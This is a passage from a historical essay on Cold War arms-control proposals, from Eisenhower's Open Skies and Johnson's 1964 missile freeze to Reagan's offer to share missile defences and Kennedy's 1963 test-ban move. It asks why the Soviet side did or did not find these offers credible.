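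Lodge wanted Stassen to drop the reservation, which he called "so damaging to us in its cold war effects". Instead, on 22 March 1956, the United States proposed a new first-phase limit of 2.5 million men each for itself and the Soviet Union. It also persuaded the British and French to remove the figure of 1.5 million from their joint plan. According to Frye, the Russians were furious.

Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, replied to Gromyko that the Western powers had never rejected 1.5 million; they had proposed 2.5 million for the first stage and were ready to negotiate a final figure (United Nations, 1956). He added that Moscow had retreated too, by dropping nuclear disarmament from its latest plan. His point about Moscow was fair, but offering to negotiate a final figure was a much weaker commitment than the 1.5 million the West had itself proposed. By the summer, Nutting and Moch had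 publicly returned to 1.5 million as the final goal, which left the Americans isolated.

The troop cuts Moscow announced between 1955 and 1960 suggest that Soviet leaders wanted a smaller army. They are weaker evidence that, under the bargain, Moscow would have gone down to 1.5 million men or let foreigners count them. It announced two rounds of cuts in 1955 and 1956 without any treaty, and in January 1960 Khrushchev announced a further reduction, to 2,423,000 men. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 432d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1960) records that Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the Council this was below the minimum Moscow had suggested in 1956.

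### Who was offering poison?

Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, observed that since the war the great powers had mostly sought "disarmament of each other". He and John Spanier developed the idea in *The Politics of Disarmament* (Spanier and Nogee, 1962), a book on Soviet-American "gamesmanship". They argued that each side filled its plans with attractive terms and then added a "joker", a condition the other side could not accept. The other side had to refuse the whole plan and so looked like an enemy of peace.

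The idea fits the troop ceiling well, if Frye was right about what Washington expected in 1952. A joker's serious weakness is that the other side can accept it. Once Moscow accepted the ceiling, the Americans had to either carry out a plan they didn't want or withdraw their own offer in front of their allies. Soviet diplomats who had suspected that Western proposals were for show could now cite an example.

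The idea fits Molotov's November 1955 answer at least as well, because he accepted aerial photography on a condition he knew would never be met.

Open Skies is harder to judge because American officials disagreed about it. On 26 January 1956, Stassen asked the National Security Council to approve a detailed policy. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), he wanted an inspection force of thirty to forty thousand people. Once inspection flights over the Soviet Union began, the United States would cut its forces to 2.5 million within the first year, if the Soviets also cut theirs. About two years after Moscow accepted Open Skies, all new nuclear production would be for peaceful purposes, but existing nuclear weapons would remain and tests would continue.

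Dulles, the secretary of state, predicted that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" to inspection on that scale, and he worried that the world would doubt Stassen's plan was sincere. To make the plan easier to accept, he asked whether a thousand inspectors could watch long-range bombers and missiles instead. Later in the meeting he was more cynical. He said that disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations", but that the United States had to seem to strive for disarmament or it would be isolated.

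Stassen answered that the best propaganda was to propose things the government was prepared to carry out. He wanted the inspectors because he thought a smaller force would give Americans a false sense of security, and he preferred no agreement to one that Moscow could evade. His demand, like Baruch's veto clause, may have been unacceptable to Moscow without being intended to be. But he also asked for approval on the condition that, if the Soviets accepted, the United States would get "one more chance to take a hard look" before going ahead, so a Soviet acceptance would not have bound the Americans to anything.

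Evangelista concludes from declassified documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. He puts this in terms of game theory, where the difference lies in how a government ranks four outcomes:

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the rival disarms | Only the rival disarms |
| Second | Both disarm | Both keep their arms |
| Third | Both keep their arms | Both disarm |
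| Worst | It disarms alone | It disarms alone |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would gain from disarming together, but each fears being the only one to do it. Good inspection can remove that fear. Better inspection will not resolve a deadlock, in which at least one government would rather continue the arms race than end it on equal terms.

At the January meeting, officials seemed to differ on whether they wanted an arms agreement at all. Humphrey, the treasury secretary, called nuclear capability "our one great advantage" and thought an agreement at low levels of strength would be fatal. Admiral Radford feared that pressure from allies would keep the United States in a bad agreement even if Moscow cheated. Eisenhower sounded more like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. He said the country was piling up weapons, which would never make it safe, because it did not know what else to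 do. But he declined to approve Stassen's policy that day, even conditionally, and asked for a draft speech to test public opinion. Evangelista's description therefore fits the government's behaviour better than the president's stated wishes.

### The concessions of 1956

The Americans lowered their demands that year. On 1 March Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that the United States would work out safeguarded arrangements to end all production of new fissile material for weapons. This would have frozen production while the United States was still far ahead.

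On 21 March the American delegation proposed testing Open Skies over a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country and exchanging small technical missions. Five days later it offered advance notice of certain troop movements. In July Lodge went further by making aerial inspection an "integral part" of disarmament instead of a precondition.

The test strip, a sensible way to make the plan safer, covered 30,000 square miles, about a third of one percent of the Soviet Union. Moscow could have chosen an area with little in it and watched how the Americans behaved. The strip should have been tolerable if fear of exposing airfields was the only obstacle. Moscow rejected it, perhaps because a successful trial would have made the full system harder to refuse. Stassen debated the sincerity of Open Skies at length with Bulganin and Khrushchev in London on 24 April, without result.

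Frye thought the concessions came too late. Six months earlier, he wrote, Lodge's position would have been very close to the Soviet one. He also blamed Washington for giving Moscow reason to demand more. Washington had told the world that it badly needed aerial photographs and had committed the president's prestige to getting them, so Moscow naturally asked for a lot in return, namely the 1.5 million ceiling.

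### Flights without permission

While the National Security Council was discussing Stassen's plan in January 1956, American balloons carrying cameras were drifting over the Soviet Union. The Air Force released about 500 of them from western Europe and Turkey that winter and claimed they were studying the weather. Many came down on Soviet territory. The Soviet government protested in early February and showed captured balloons and cameras to journalists in Moscow. Eisenhower stopped the launches, and about six weeks later his delegation proposed the test strip.

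The balloons drifted with the wind and produced few useful photographs, whereas a pilot could steer the U-2. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union began in July 1956, the same month that Gromyko called the proposed Open Skies flights "notorious". It is unclear whether he knew about the U-2 when he spoke. The secret flights cannot have originally caused Soviet hostility to Open Skies, because that hostility had been growing since the previous autumn.

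The U-2 flights made the offer look worse in hindsight. According to the State Department, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, Eisenhower acknowledged the flights and said they were necessary because there was no Open Skies agreement. To Moscow, this must have sounded as though the United States would photograph Soviet territory with or without Soviet consent. If so, by rejecting Open Skies the Soviet Union had given up only the right to photograph American territory in return.

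The U-2 flights also tested Khrushchev's fear that exposure would tempt the Americans to attack. They did not attack, and he seems to have overestimated the likelihood of war. The photographs helped persuade American analysts that the Soviet bomber force was smaller than they had thought, which weakened the case for building more American bombers. But military planners also used the photographs to choose targets, as Khrushchev had expected.

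The subcommittee made its last report in September 1957. Experts on surprise attack met in Geneva the next year and gave up after thirty sessions. American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in 1960, and the two governments stopped arguing about whether to allow aircraft to do it.

### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in May 1989, this time as an agreement among members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The resulting Treaty on Open Skies differed from Eisenhower's offer in most details. Their governments signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002.

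| | Eisenhower's offer, 1955 | The treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flights | No limit stated | A yearly quota, with 42 flights over the United States and 42 over Russia and Belarus together |
| Cameras | No limit stated | Ordinary photographs no sharper than 30 centimetres, using equipment that any member can buy |
| People on board | Not stated | Observers from the country below, which may also insist on supplying the aircraft |
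| Who gets the pictures | The country that took them | Every member that pays for copies |
| Territory | The United States and the Soviet Union | All the territory of more than thirty countries |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but cannot make out a man's newspaper like the one shown in the brochure that Khrushchev took home from Geneva. Observers can check that the crew uses only the permitted cameras and keeps to the agreed route. Because everyone can get the pictures, a small country without satellites learns as much from a flight as the United States does. McDonnell recommends this sort of balance, in which inspection can catch cheating without becoming intelligence collection that favours one side.

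Even so, these rules would not have solved Khrushchev's main problem in 1955. A camera that can distinguish a tank from a truck can also find an airfield. If the two countries had adopted the same terms then, 42 flights a year would have been more than enough for American planners to learn where the Soviet bombers were.

By 1989, accepting inspection flights had become much safer for Moscow, mostly for reasons outside the treaty. Satellites had already shown the Americans where Soviet airfields were, so refusing the flights could no longer hide them. The Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads on missiles, including some in submarines, so it could retaliate even if it lost every bomber.

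The negotiations give some idea of how much politics mattered. In 1990, with the Cold War nearly over, Soviet negotiators still wanted to close certain areas to flights and restrict the cameras, and the talks stalled. They made progress again only after the failed coup of August 1991, and by the time the treaty was signed the Soviet Union no longer existed. Moscow got limits on the cameras and the right to supply the aircraft, but not the closed areas. The design probably made the treaty easier to accept, though a similar one had not been enough for the Soviet government in 1990. It probably also helped the treaty last. Members flew more than 1,500 missions, including many after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

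The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020. It complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region on the Baltic, and near the border with Georgia. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, also said that Moscow appeared to be using the photographs to help it target infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Soviet officials had said something very similar about American photographs in 1955. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee not to pass pictures of its territory to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left on 18 December 2021.

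## The missile freeze of 1964 and Reagan's promise to share missile defences

In January 1964 the United States offered the Soviet Union a freeze on both sides' long-range nuclear forces. President Lyndon Johnson sent the proposal to the eighteen-country disarmament conference in Geneva, which Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up in 1961. In his *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964), he asked both sides to "explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles". He meant long-range missiles and bombers, and the defences against them. The freeze was the last of five proposals, after older ideas such as observation posts and an end to making fissile material for weapons. Johnson said that none of the five could endanger anyone's safety.

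The American lead in warheads had fallen to about five to one by 1965 and was about to shrink quickly. Warheads are only a rough guide to the lead a freeze would have preserved, since Johnson wanted to limit the missiles and bombers that carry them. But the trend suggests that Moscow would have given up much more by accepting a freeze in 1964 than in 1953, when it was still years away from catching up.

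### What Washington wanted to freeze

The freeze came out of an argument within the American government. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had wanted to propose that both countries cut their missiles and bombers by 30 percent without waiting for cuts in conventional forces. The rest of the government would not agree, according to the agency's own history of the Johnson years, which was classified at the time.

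A 30 percent cut would have preserved the American lead just as well. If the leading power has 1,000 missiles and bombers and the trailing power has 200, cutting both by 30 percent leaves 700 and 140, which is still a five-to-one advantage.

| Plan | Leading power | Trailing power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Cut of 30 percent each | 700 | 140 | 5 to 1 |
| Both cut to a low ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 |

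The last row is close to Gromyko's proposal of September 1962 that the two countries keep a limited number of missiles while they disarmed. He gave no number, and 50 is only an illustration. The United States had objected to an earlier Soviet plan to abolish all missiles and bombers at the start, because that would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger conventional forces. Each government preferred the calculation that favoured it, as both had in 1946.

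Johnson's advisers also thought about how the proposals would look. Bundy wrote that January, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, that the United States was offering "a dozen or more ways to begin". He wanted to present it as a country ready to start wherever others would meet it halfway. Somebody wrote "emphasis" by hand beside the freeze on strategic weapons and "No" beside a halt to all arms production. Bundy did insist that the United States should be prepared to negotiate every item on the list on its own terms. If Frye was right, Washington's troop ceiling of 1952 did not meet that standard.

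### The inspectors

A country that agrees to stop building missiles can build them in secret, so the Americans wanted inspection. They had trouble deciding how much. In June 1964 the Committee of Principals, a group of senior officials who settled arms control policy, met to discuss a paper on the subject. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions* from the meeting lists four points on which they still disagreed:

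- how to control missile launchers
- how far to limit research and the testing of prototypes
- which missile defences to include
- whether spot inspections also needed surveillance from the air

Anyone who remembered Open Skies would have recognised the last point. The officials also worried that explaining how they would verify the freeze might reveal their intelligence sources, which were by then very good. The arms control agency was willing to rely on these sources more heavily than the CIA or the Defense Department was, and because of this dispute the American plan never specified how many inspections it would require. Officials also thought that leaving the number open would help them in bargaining. A Soviet planner who read the proposal could not tell whether he would be agreeing to a few visits a year or to hundreds.

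The plan dropped a demand that had caused trouble in earlier talks, that inspectors count the weapons each side already had. But when the American delegate presented the plan in August, the Soviet side still called the inspection excessive. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans gave up inspection, but he made no counter-offer. In March the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had described the traditional Soviet policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament". A note in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that he was talking about closed nuclear plants, but the policy would also have ruled out inspecting a freeze, because a freeze involved no disarmament.

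Inspection may not have been the main obstacle. On 28 July, a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because "the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964). The Americans had given some details of their inspection plan on 9 July but had not yet presented it in full. If the minister was right, the Russians disliked the freeze before they knew how much inspection came with it. According to the arms control agency's history, however, Moscow mostly reserved judgment until August.

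### What Moscow would have lost

The Soviets first complained that the freeze did not cover shorter-range missiles and would have allowed the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. Moscow especially opposed this force because West Germany would take part. The complaint about the fleet was accurate. American officials had agreed among themselves that the freeze should not stop it, and they expected the negotiations to last three or four years, by which time the fleet might already exist.

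According to the arms control agency's history, the freeze failed because the Soviet Union would not accept measures that "preserved U.S. nuclear superiority". This is an American reading of Soviet motives, but the agency had proposed the freeze and had no obvious reason to make Moscow's objection sound reasonable.

American generals judged such offers much as Soviet planners would have, by asking which side would benefit. Johnson had also proposed that both countries stop making fissile material for weapons, and Moscow refused partly because it might have to reveal how much it had. Soviet stocks were still much smaller than American ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might then no longer favour the United States. By the same reasoning, Soviet planners should have waited for the gap to narrow before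 agreeing.

By 1967 the Chiefs wanted a freeze that would have been even less equal. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1967), they insisted that planned improvements to American missiles go ahead under any agreement. One of these was the MIRV, which put several warheads on one missile and aimed each at a different target, so a country could add warheads without building more missiles. The Chiefs opposed even mentioning MIRVs to the Russians, in case it helped them develop their own. Johnson's original proposal had covered the kinds of missile as well as the numbers, and not everyone in Washington agreed with the Chiefs. But if the Chiefs had got their way, the Soviet Union would have accepted a limit on missile numbers without knowing that the Americans had a way around it.

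The 1964 offer would have been unattractive to the Soviet Union even if it had trusted Johnson. If the United States had cancelled the NATO fleet, improved nothing and kept its word completely, the freeze would still have held the Soviet Union at its existing disadvantage.

The Soviet Union still had a reasonable case for accepting the freeze. It could have saved the money it went on to spend on missiles, and it may already have had enough bombs to deter an attack, though a cautious planner would have wanted more.

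The Soviet response doesn't look like a general bias against American ideas, because Moscow was willing to act alongside the Americans when it could reverse the step and nobody would check. In April 1964 Johnson announced a further cut of 20 percent in plutonium production and 40 percent in uranium production over four years, and Khrushchev announced reductions of his own by prior arrangement. There was no treaty or inspection, and the arms control agency doubted that Moscow kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

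The Soviet Union's own proposals were no fairer. On 28 January, a week after Johnson's message, it proposed that countries destroy all their bombers, and Tsarapkin was still promoting the idea in the summer, according to a United Nations record of the talks. The United States had always been far ahead in long-range bombers, so it would have had to give up many more of them.

The refusal did not depend on Khrushchev either, who lost power in October 1964. Johnson kept trying, and in a later message to the conference, published by the American Presidency Project, he urged it to look for terms that would make the freeze "acceptable to all". In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs still noted a lack of Soviet interest. The two governments did agree to freeze their missile launchers in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, as one would expect if its inferiority had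 been the problem. But the agreement also required no foreign inspectors, because each side could count the other's launchers from satellites. Both of Moscow's objections had gone by the time it signed, so we cannot tell from the agreement which had mattered more.

### Reagan's missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find a way to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. That spring he began to suggest that the United States could one day give the defence to the Soviet Union. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons but was behind in much of the technology the defence would need. Reagan was offering to close that gap, whereas Johnson's proposed freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind.

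Soviet leaders feared the shield because a defence can make it safer to attack first. Suppose, as an invented example, that each country has 1,000 missiles and that a shield, if a country has one, stops nine out of ten incoming missiles. The United States fires all of its missiles, one at each Soviet missile, and nine out of ten that arrive destroy their target. The Soviet Union then fires back whatever is left.

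| Who has a shield | Soviet missiles left after an American attack | Soviet missiles that reach the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 100 | 100 |
| Only the United States | 100 | 10 |
| Both countries | 910 | 91 |

The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which would give the Soviet Union more to fire back. It still shows that if only one side has a shield, the other loses most of its ability to retaliate, but if both sides have one, that ability hardly changes. Sharing the shield would therefore have dealt with the danger that worried Moscow. If the Americans had built one and not shared it, the Soviet Union would have been in the position shown in the middle row.

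In the earlier notation, the value of a kept promise (*S*) might well have been higher than the value of refusing (*R*), but the value of a broken one (*I*) was far lower. To accept, the Soviet Union would have had to be very confident that the Americans would share.

### From Geneva to Reykjavik

Reagan made the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, at their first summit in Geneva in November 1985. Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

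The following June, Reagan gave his senior officials written guidance on how the offer should work, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. He wrote that he thought the Soviets opposed SDI because they "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", and he wanted a proposal that would answer this fear. Both countries would continue their research, and when either was ready to test a defence, it would invite the other to watch. Neither would deploy defences until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles, and they would then deploy them in step with the reductions. Once tests had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it with the other country, and eventually the United States would share with "all responsible nations".

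This plan was much more careful than the bare promise. Soviet observers at the tests would have learned something about the system before Moscow had to depend on it, and the ban on early deployment would have kept the Soviet Union out of the middle row for a while. The weak point was the order of the last steps, because the Soviet Union would be giving up missiles it already had in return for a defence that nobody had invented. Baruch's plan had also left the most important American step until late.

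Reagan wrote to Gorbachev on 25 July 1986. The White House announced the letter but kept its contents private (Reagan Library, 1986). The contents leaked, and Time reported that Reagan had proposed a transition to a world in which both powers could have large-scale defences, with no deployment for at least seven and a half years. The earliest deployment would therefore have been in early 1994, five years after Reagan had to leave office. In talking points on the letter, published by the U.S. State Department, the White House said that SDI was "NOT a bargaining chip" and that the president was determined to continue the programme, including tests.

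Gorbachev wanted to stop the programme well before that point. In a letter now in the National Security Archive, written before his next summit with Reagan, he proposed that both sides confine their work to laboratories and observe the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for up to fifteen years. The 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defences, and either country could leave it on six months' notice. Gorbachev said his plan would show that neither side was seeking military superiority, and he assured Reagan that the Soviet Union could defeat American defences if it had to.

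Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts. Under Reagan's last proposal, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), both countries would pledge not to leave the 1972 treaty for ten years, while continuing the research, development and testing that it permitted. The talks collapsed because they disagreed about what it permitted. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* explains that the American position would have allowed both countries to test space-based defences, while Gorbachev wanted to change the treaty so that it allowed only laboratory research.

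The sharing promise came up during the argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, which repeats another newspaper's account, Gorbachev said he wanted no part of it and did not believe Reagan would share. "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us," he added. Histories of the summit often quote a longer version in which he also mentions machine tools and dairy equipment, but his point is the same in both.

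### Why Gorbachev did not believe it

He had a good argument, because a government that will not sell its rival a drill, which has little military value, seems unlikely to hand over the most advanced defence it has ever built. Reagan himself had restricted sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. He later lifted some of the restrictions, but the United States and its allies still kept a long list of technology they would not sell to communist countries. Anyone promised a share of a technology that doesn't exist yet, as with recent offers to share the benefits of AI, has to judge the promise largely by what the other side shares now.

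The comparison isn't perfect. The trade restrictions were meant partly to punish the Soviet Union and partly to keep its economy and army from benefiting. Under Reagan's plan, the Americans would have had a reason to share, because they wanted Moscow to give up its missiles and it would be less likely to do so without a shield. But that reason would have been weaker once the missiles were gone, and sharing came towards the end of the plan.

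Reagan also could not make the promise for his successors. At the time of the letter he had two and a half years left in office, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought that even the decision whether to deploy was five or six years away. Shultz's own worry was that later presidents would drop the programme, and he told Reagan at a meeting on 13 June that the key aim was "how to lock in SDI". A treaty could have bound them to share it as well. But Gorbachev was then arguing with the Americans about what an existing treaty on missile defence meant, so he had little reason to think that another would settle the matter.

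Atoms for Peace had also promised to share the benefits of a new technology, but the Americans could begin that with a few kilograms of uranium and a reactor school. In 1986 they had no working shield to share. They could have answered Gorbachev's complaint with little sacrifice by selling the Soviet Union more drilling equipment. That would have been better evidence than another assurance that they would share a missile defence, though not proof.

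Gorbachev might have refused even a promise he believed, because Soviet forces would have depended on a defence designed by American engineers, who would know its weaknesses best. In the newspaper version of his answer, he said both that he didn't want what Reagan offered and that he didn't believe the offer. Reykjavik is therefore good evidence that the promise lacked credibility, but it doesn't show that Gorbachev would have accepted if he had trusted Reagan.

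Gorbachev might also have worried too much. Reagan said in his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986) that he had offered to eliminate all Soviet and American ballistic missiles by 1996. If both countries had done that, an American shield would have had very few missiles to stop, and it would have mattered less whether Moscow had one. The danger was that the talks could have broken down before 1996, with American tests well advanced and many Soviet missiles already gone. After the summit, in remarks printed by the Los Angeles Times (1986), Gorbachev said publicly that the American administration was seeking "a breakthrough via SDI" to military superiority.

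### Whether Reagan and his officials meant it

Reagan almost certainly meant his offer to share missile defences. The guidance of June 1986 was only for his own officials, and he repeated the plan, including the shared knowledge, to Shultz the next day. The offer also fits his wider aims. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) describes his efforts to eliminate the possibility of nuclear war, and a shield for one country would have suited that goal poorly.

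His officials had other priorities. In the record of the June meeting, Shultz talks about using SDI to keep Soviet reductions going, while Reagan brings up sharing. Two days after Reykjavik, National Security Council staff wrote talking points, quoted in another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, that described the programme's aim as effective defences "for the U.S. and our allies". Paul Nitze, a senior adviser on arms control, had doubts about SDI itself, according to War on the Rocks. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of his biography, recounts that he wanted to use SDI to get an agreement, and that some officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council therefore suspected him of planning to trade it away. People who distrusted a colleague for being willing to bargain over SDI would probably not have been keen to give it to the Soviet Union.

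This evidence is indirect, and an official could have doubted the promise without thinking it impossible. The promise was also hard to carry out, because fully sharing a defence would have shown Soviet engineers how it worked and made it easier for them to defeat. The Americans would have had to accept a less reliable defence for themselves.

So Gorbachev could have believed Reagan was honest and still thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to get the shield. Sharing it would depend on future presidents, Congress, and a Pentagon that was reluctant to give up much simpler technology. The United States never deployed the system Reagan had in mind, so nobody found out whether a later president would have shared it.

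## Two offers by the stronger side that were believed: Kennedy in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1988

On 10 June 1963, seven months before Johnson proposed his missile freeze, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States and Britain that banned such tests. The Americans probably had more than five times as many warheads as the Soviets. Khrushchev had rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal even though he called Eisenhower sincere, but he accepted Kennedy's offer and praised him.

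### The quarrel over inspectors

Both governments had long seen a halt to nuclear testing partly as a way to win public opinion. In May 1954 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, and that August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if Moscow and London did too. All three countries carried out some last tests before negotiations opened on 31 October. The pause lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed about two weeks later, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

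The negotiators argued mostly about inspection. Instruments can detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, then for 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. At the end of 1962, Khrushchev suggested 2 or 3.

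If the only purpose had been to catch secret tests, the two sides should have been able to compromise between three and five visits. But Eisenhower had also seen inspection as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Khrushchev's son later gave much the same reason for the Soviet refusal of Open Skies.

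### The speech and the treaty

Kennedy spent most of his *American University Commencement* address (1963) on attitudes to peace, and asked Americans to re-examine their own. He praised Soviet achievements in science and recalled that the Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War. He also called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed world tension mainly on the communist drive to impose a system on others. He then announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States was suspending atmospheric tests and would not be the first to resume them.

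Murrow (1963), the head of the United States Information Agency, told Kennedy in a memorandum that *Izvestia*, the Soviet government's newspaper, had printed the whole speech, including its criticism. Realtime1960s' *Izvestia Publishes JFK Speech for Soviet Citizenry* dates the printing to 12 June and gives the paper's circulation as more than 4.5 million.

Around 14 June 1963, Khrushchev told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that he might accept a partial test ban that excluded underground tests. The Americans had raised the idea in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had rejected it out of hand until late spring 1963. On 2 July he offered it publicly in East Berlin, presenting it as an old Soviet proposal that Western demands for inspection had blocked.

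Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, and Lord Hailsham, his British colleague, met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. According to the U.S. State Department, the two negotiators answered that their governments preferred a ban on all tests but would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries initialled the treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

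On 26 July Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to another U.S. State Department record. He already had his treaty by then, so it was easy to be gracious. *Izvestia* had printed the speech before the bargaining in Moscow, which makes the printing better evidence of how Moscow received it.

But Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to the talks in private, so the speech did not bring them about. Harriman expected little from the talks. On 13 June he said that if the Americans thought Moscow would refuse, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as a propaganda exercise, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963).

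### What the suspension cost

Critics object that Kennedy gave up very little, because the United States had recently finished a large series of tests. The State Department's *Memorandum of the President’s Decisions, June 20* (1962) records that he aimed to complete that series the following month, allowing for delays.

The August memorandum strengthens the objection. Kennedy suspended testing partly because American officials expected a new Soviet series soon, while the United States "would not be ready until the summer of 1964". The Americans therefore gave up no atmospheric tests for about a year, and the suspension made a new Soviet series more embarrassing for Moscow.

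The United States quietly continued to prepare for atmospheric nuclear tests. Nine days after the speech, the State Department's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) recorded that work on overseas tests could go ahead with little extra "noise" through July. Officials also agreed that a naval airport programme was an adequate cover story for improvements at Johnston Island, a Pacific test site. On 21 June Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attended a meeting on proposed tests for a 1964 series, according to his *Office Diary* (1963).

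If Khrushchev had known about this, he could have called the suspension a fraud. But Kennedy had promised only that the United States would not be the first to resume testing, and the Soviet Union had been the first to resume in 1961. A president would have had good reason to prepare for 1964 whether he meant to keep his word or break it. The suspension also gave up too little to work as a costly signal.

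### Why Khrushchev could accept

Khrushchev did not need to know much about Kennedy's intentions, because the treaty posed little risk to the Soviet Union. It required no inspections on Soviet territory. If the United States broke it by testing in the atmosphere, Moscow would probably find out quickly and could resume its own tests. In the earlier notation, accepting an insincere offer (*I*) was only slightly worse than refusing (*R*), so Khrushchev needed very little trust in Kennedy to accept.

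The treaty also left the Soviet Union room to catch up, whereas Johnson's freeze would have kept it behind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the diplomat Llewellyn Thompson had apparently told Dobrynin that the Americans were ahead in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that Moscow could catch up under a partial ban.

Moscow still had some reason to hesitate. According to a Hoover Institution history, it had earlier resisted a test ban that left out underground tests, partly because it thought the Americans and British would have a technical advantage in them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then supported the treaty only on condition that the White House met their demands on further testing, and underground tests became routine. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to stop improving its weapons, which made the treaty easier to accept but limited its effect on the arms race.

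For countries that were further behind, the treaty was closer to a freeze. China had not yet tested a bomb, France had only recently begun, and testing underground costs more. Murrow reported that most French newspapers rejected what they called an attempt to "slam the door of the nuclear club" and attributed the speech to Kennedy's and Macmillan's domestic troubles. Beijing thought the talks were aimed at China. Both countries refused to sign and went on to test in the atmosphere for years. They responded to a joint American and Soviet offer much as Moscow had responded to earlier American ones.

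### Had Khrushchev already made up his mind?

The Americans had been offering a partial test ban for years before Khrushchev accepted it in 1963. An essay in the New York Review of Books attributes his decision to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and to his desperation to escape the cost of the arms race. In December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests.

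Harriman sent Washington a different theory during the negotiations. He thought Khrushchev, who was fighting China for leadership of the communist movement, wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty so that China would be isolated.

Either explanation makes Kennedy's speech less important. The Cuban crisis cannot fully explain why Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, because he kept rejecting one for months afterward. He changed his position at about the time of the speech, but the quarrel with China was also getting worse that summer. The speech probably helped with the timing and made it easier for Khrushchev to defend an agreement. There is much less reason to think that he opposed an agreement until the speech persuaded him.

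### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed this kind of unilateral step in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One country makes a conciliatory move without waiting for a treaty and invites its rival to respond. If the rival does, the first country makes a larger move.

Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. The magazine *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987) quotes Osgood's more detailed rules, which say that a country should announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, vary the steps between fields such as science, trade and arms, and continue for a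 considerable time even if the rival does not respond at once.

A single small step proves little, because an insincere government could take it and still gain from the deception, but a series is harder to fake. If a government gains 10 by fooling a rival and gives up 2 with each step, it breaks even after five steps and loses by taking a sixth. But Osgood also wanted the steps to be reversible. A government that can later recover what it gave up loses less with each step, so it can keep up the pretence for longer.

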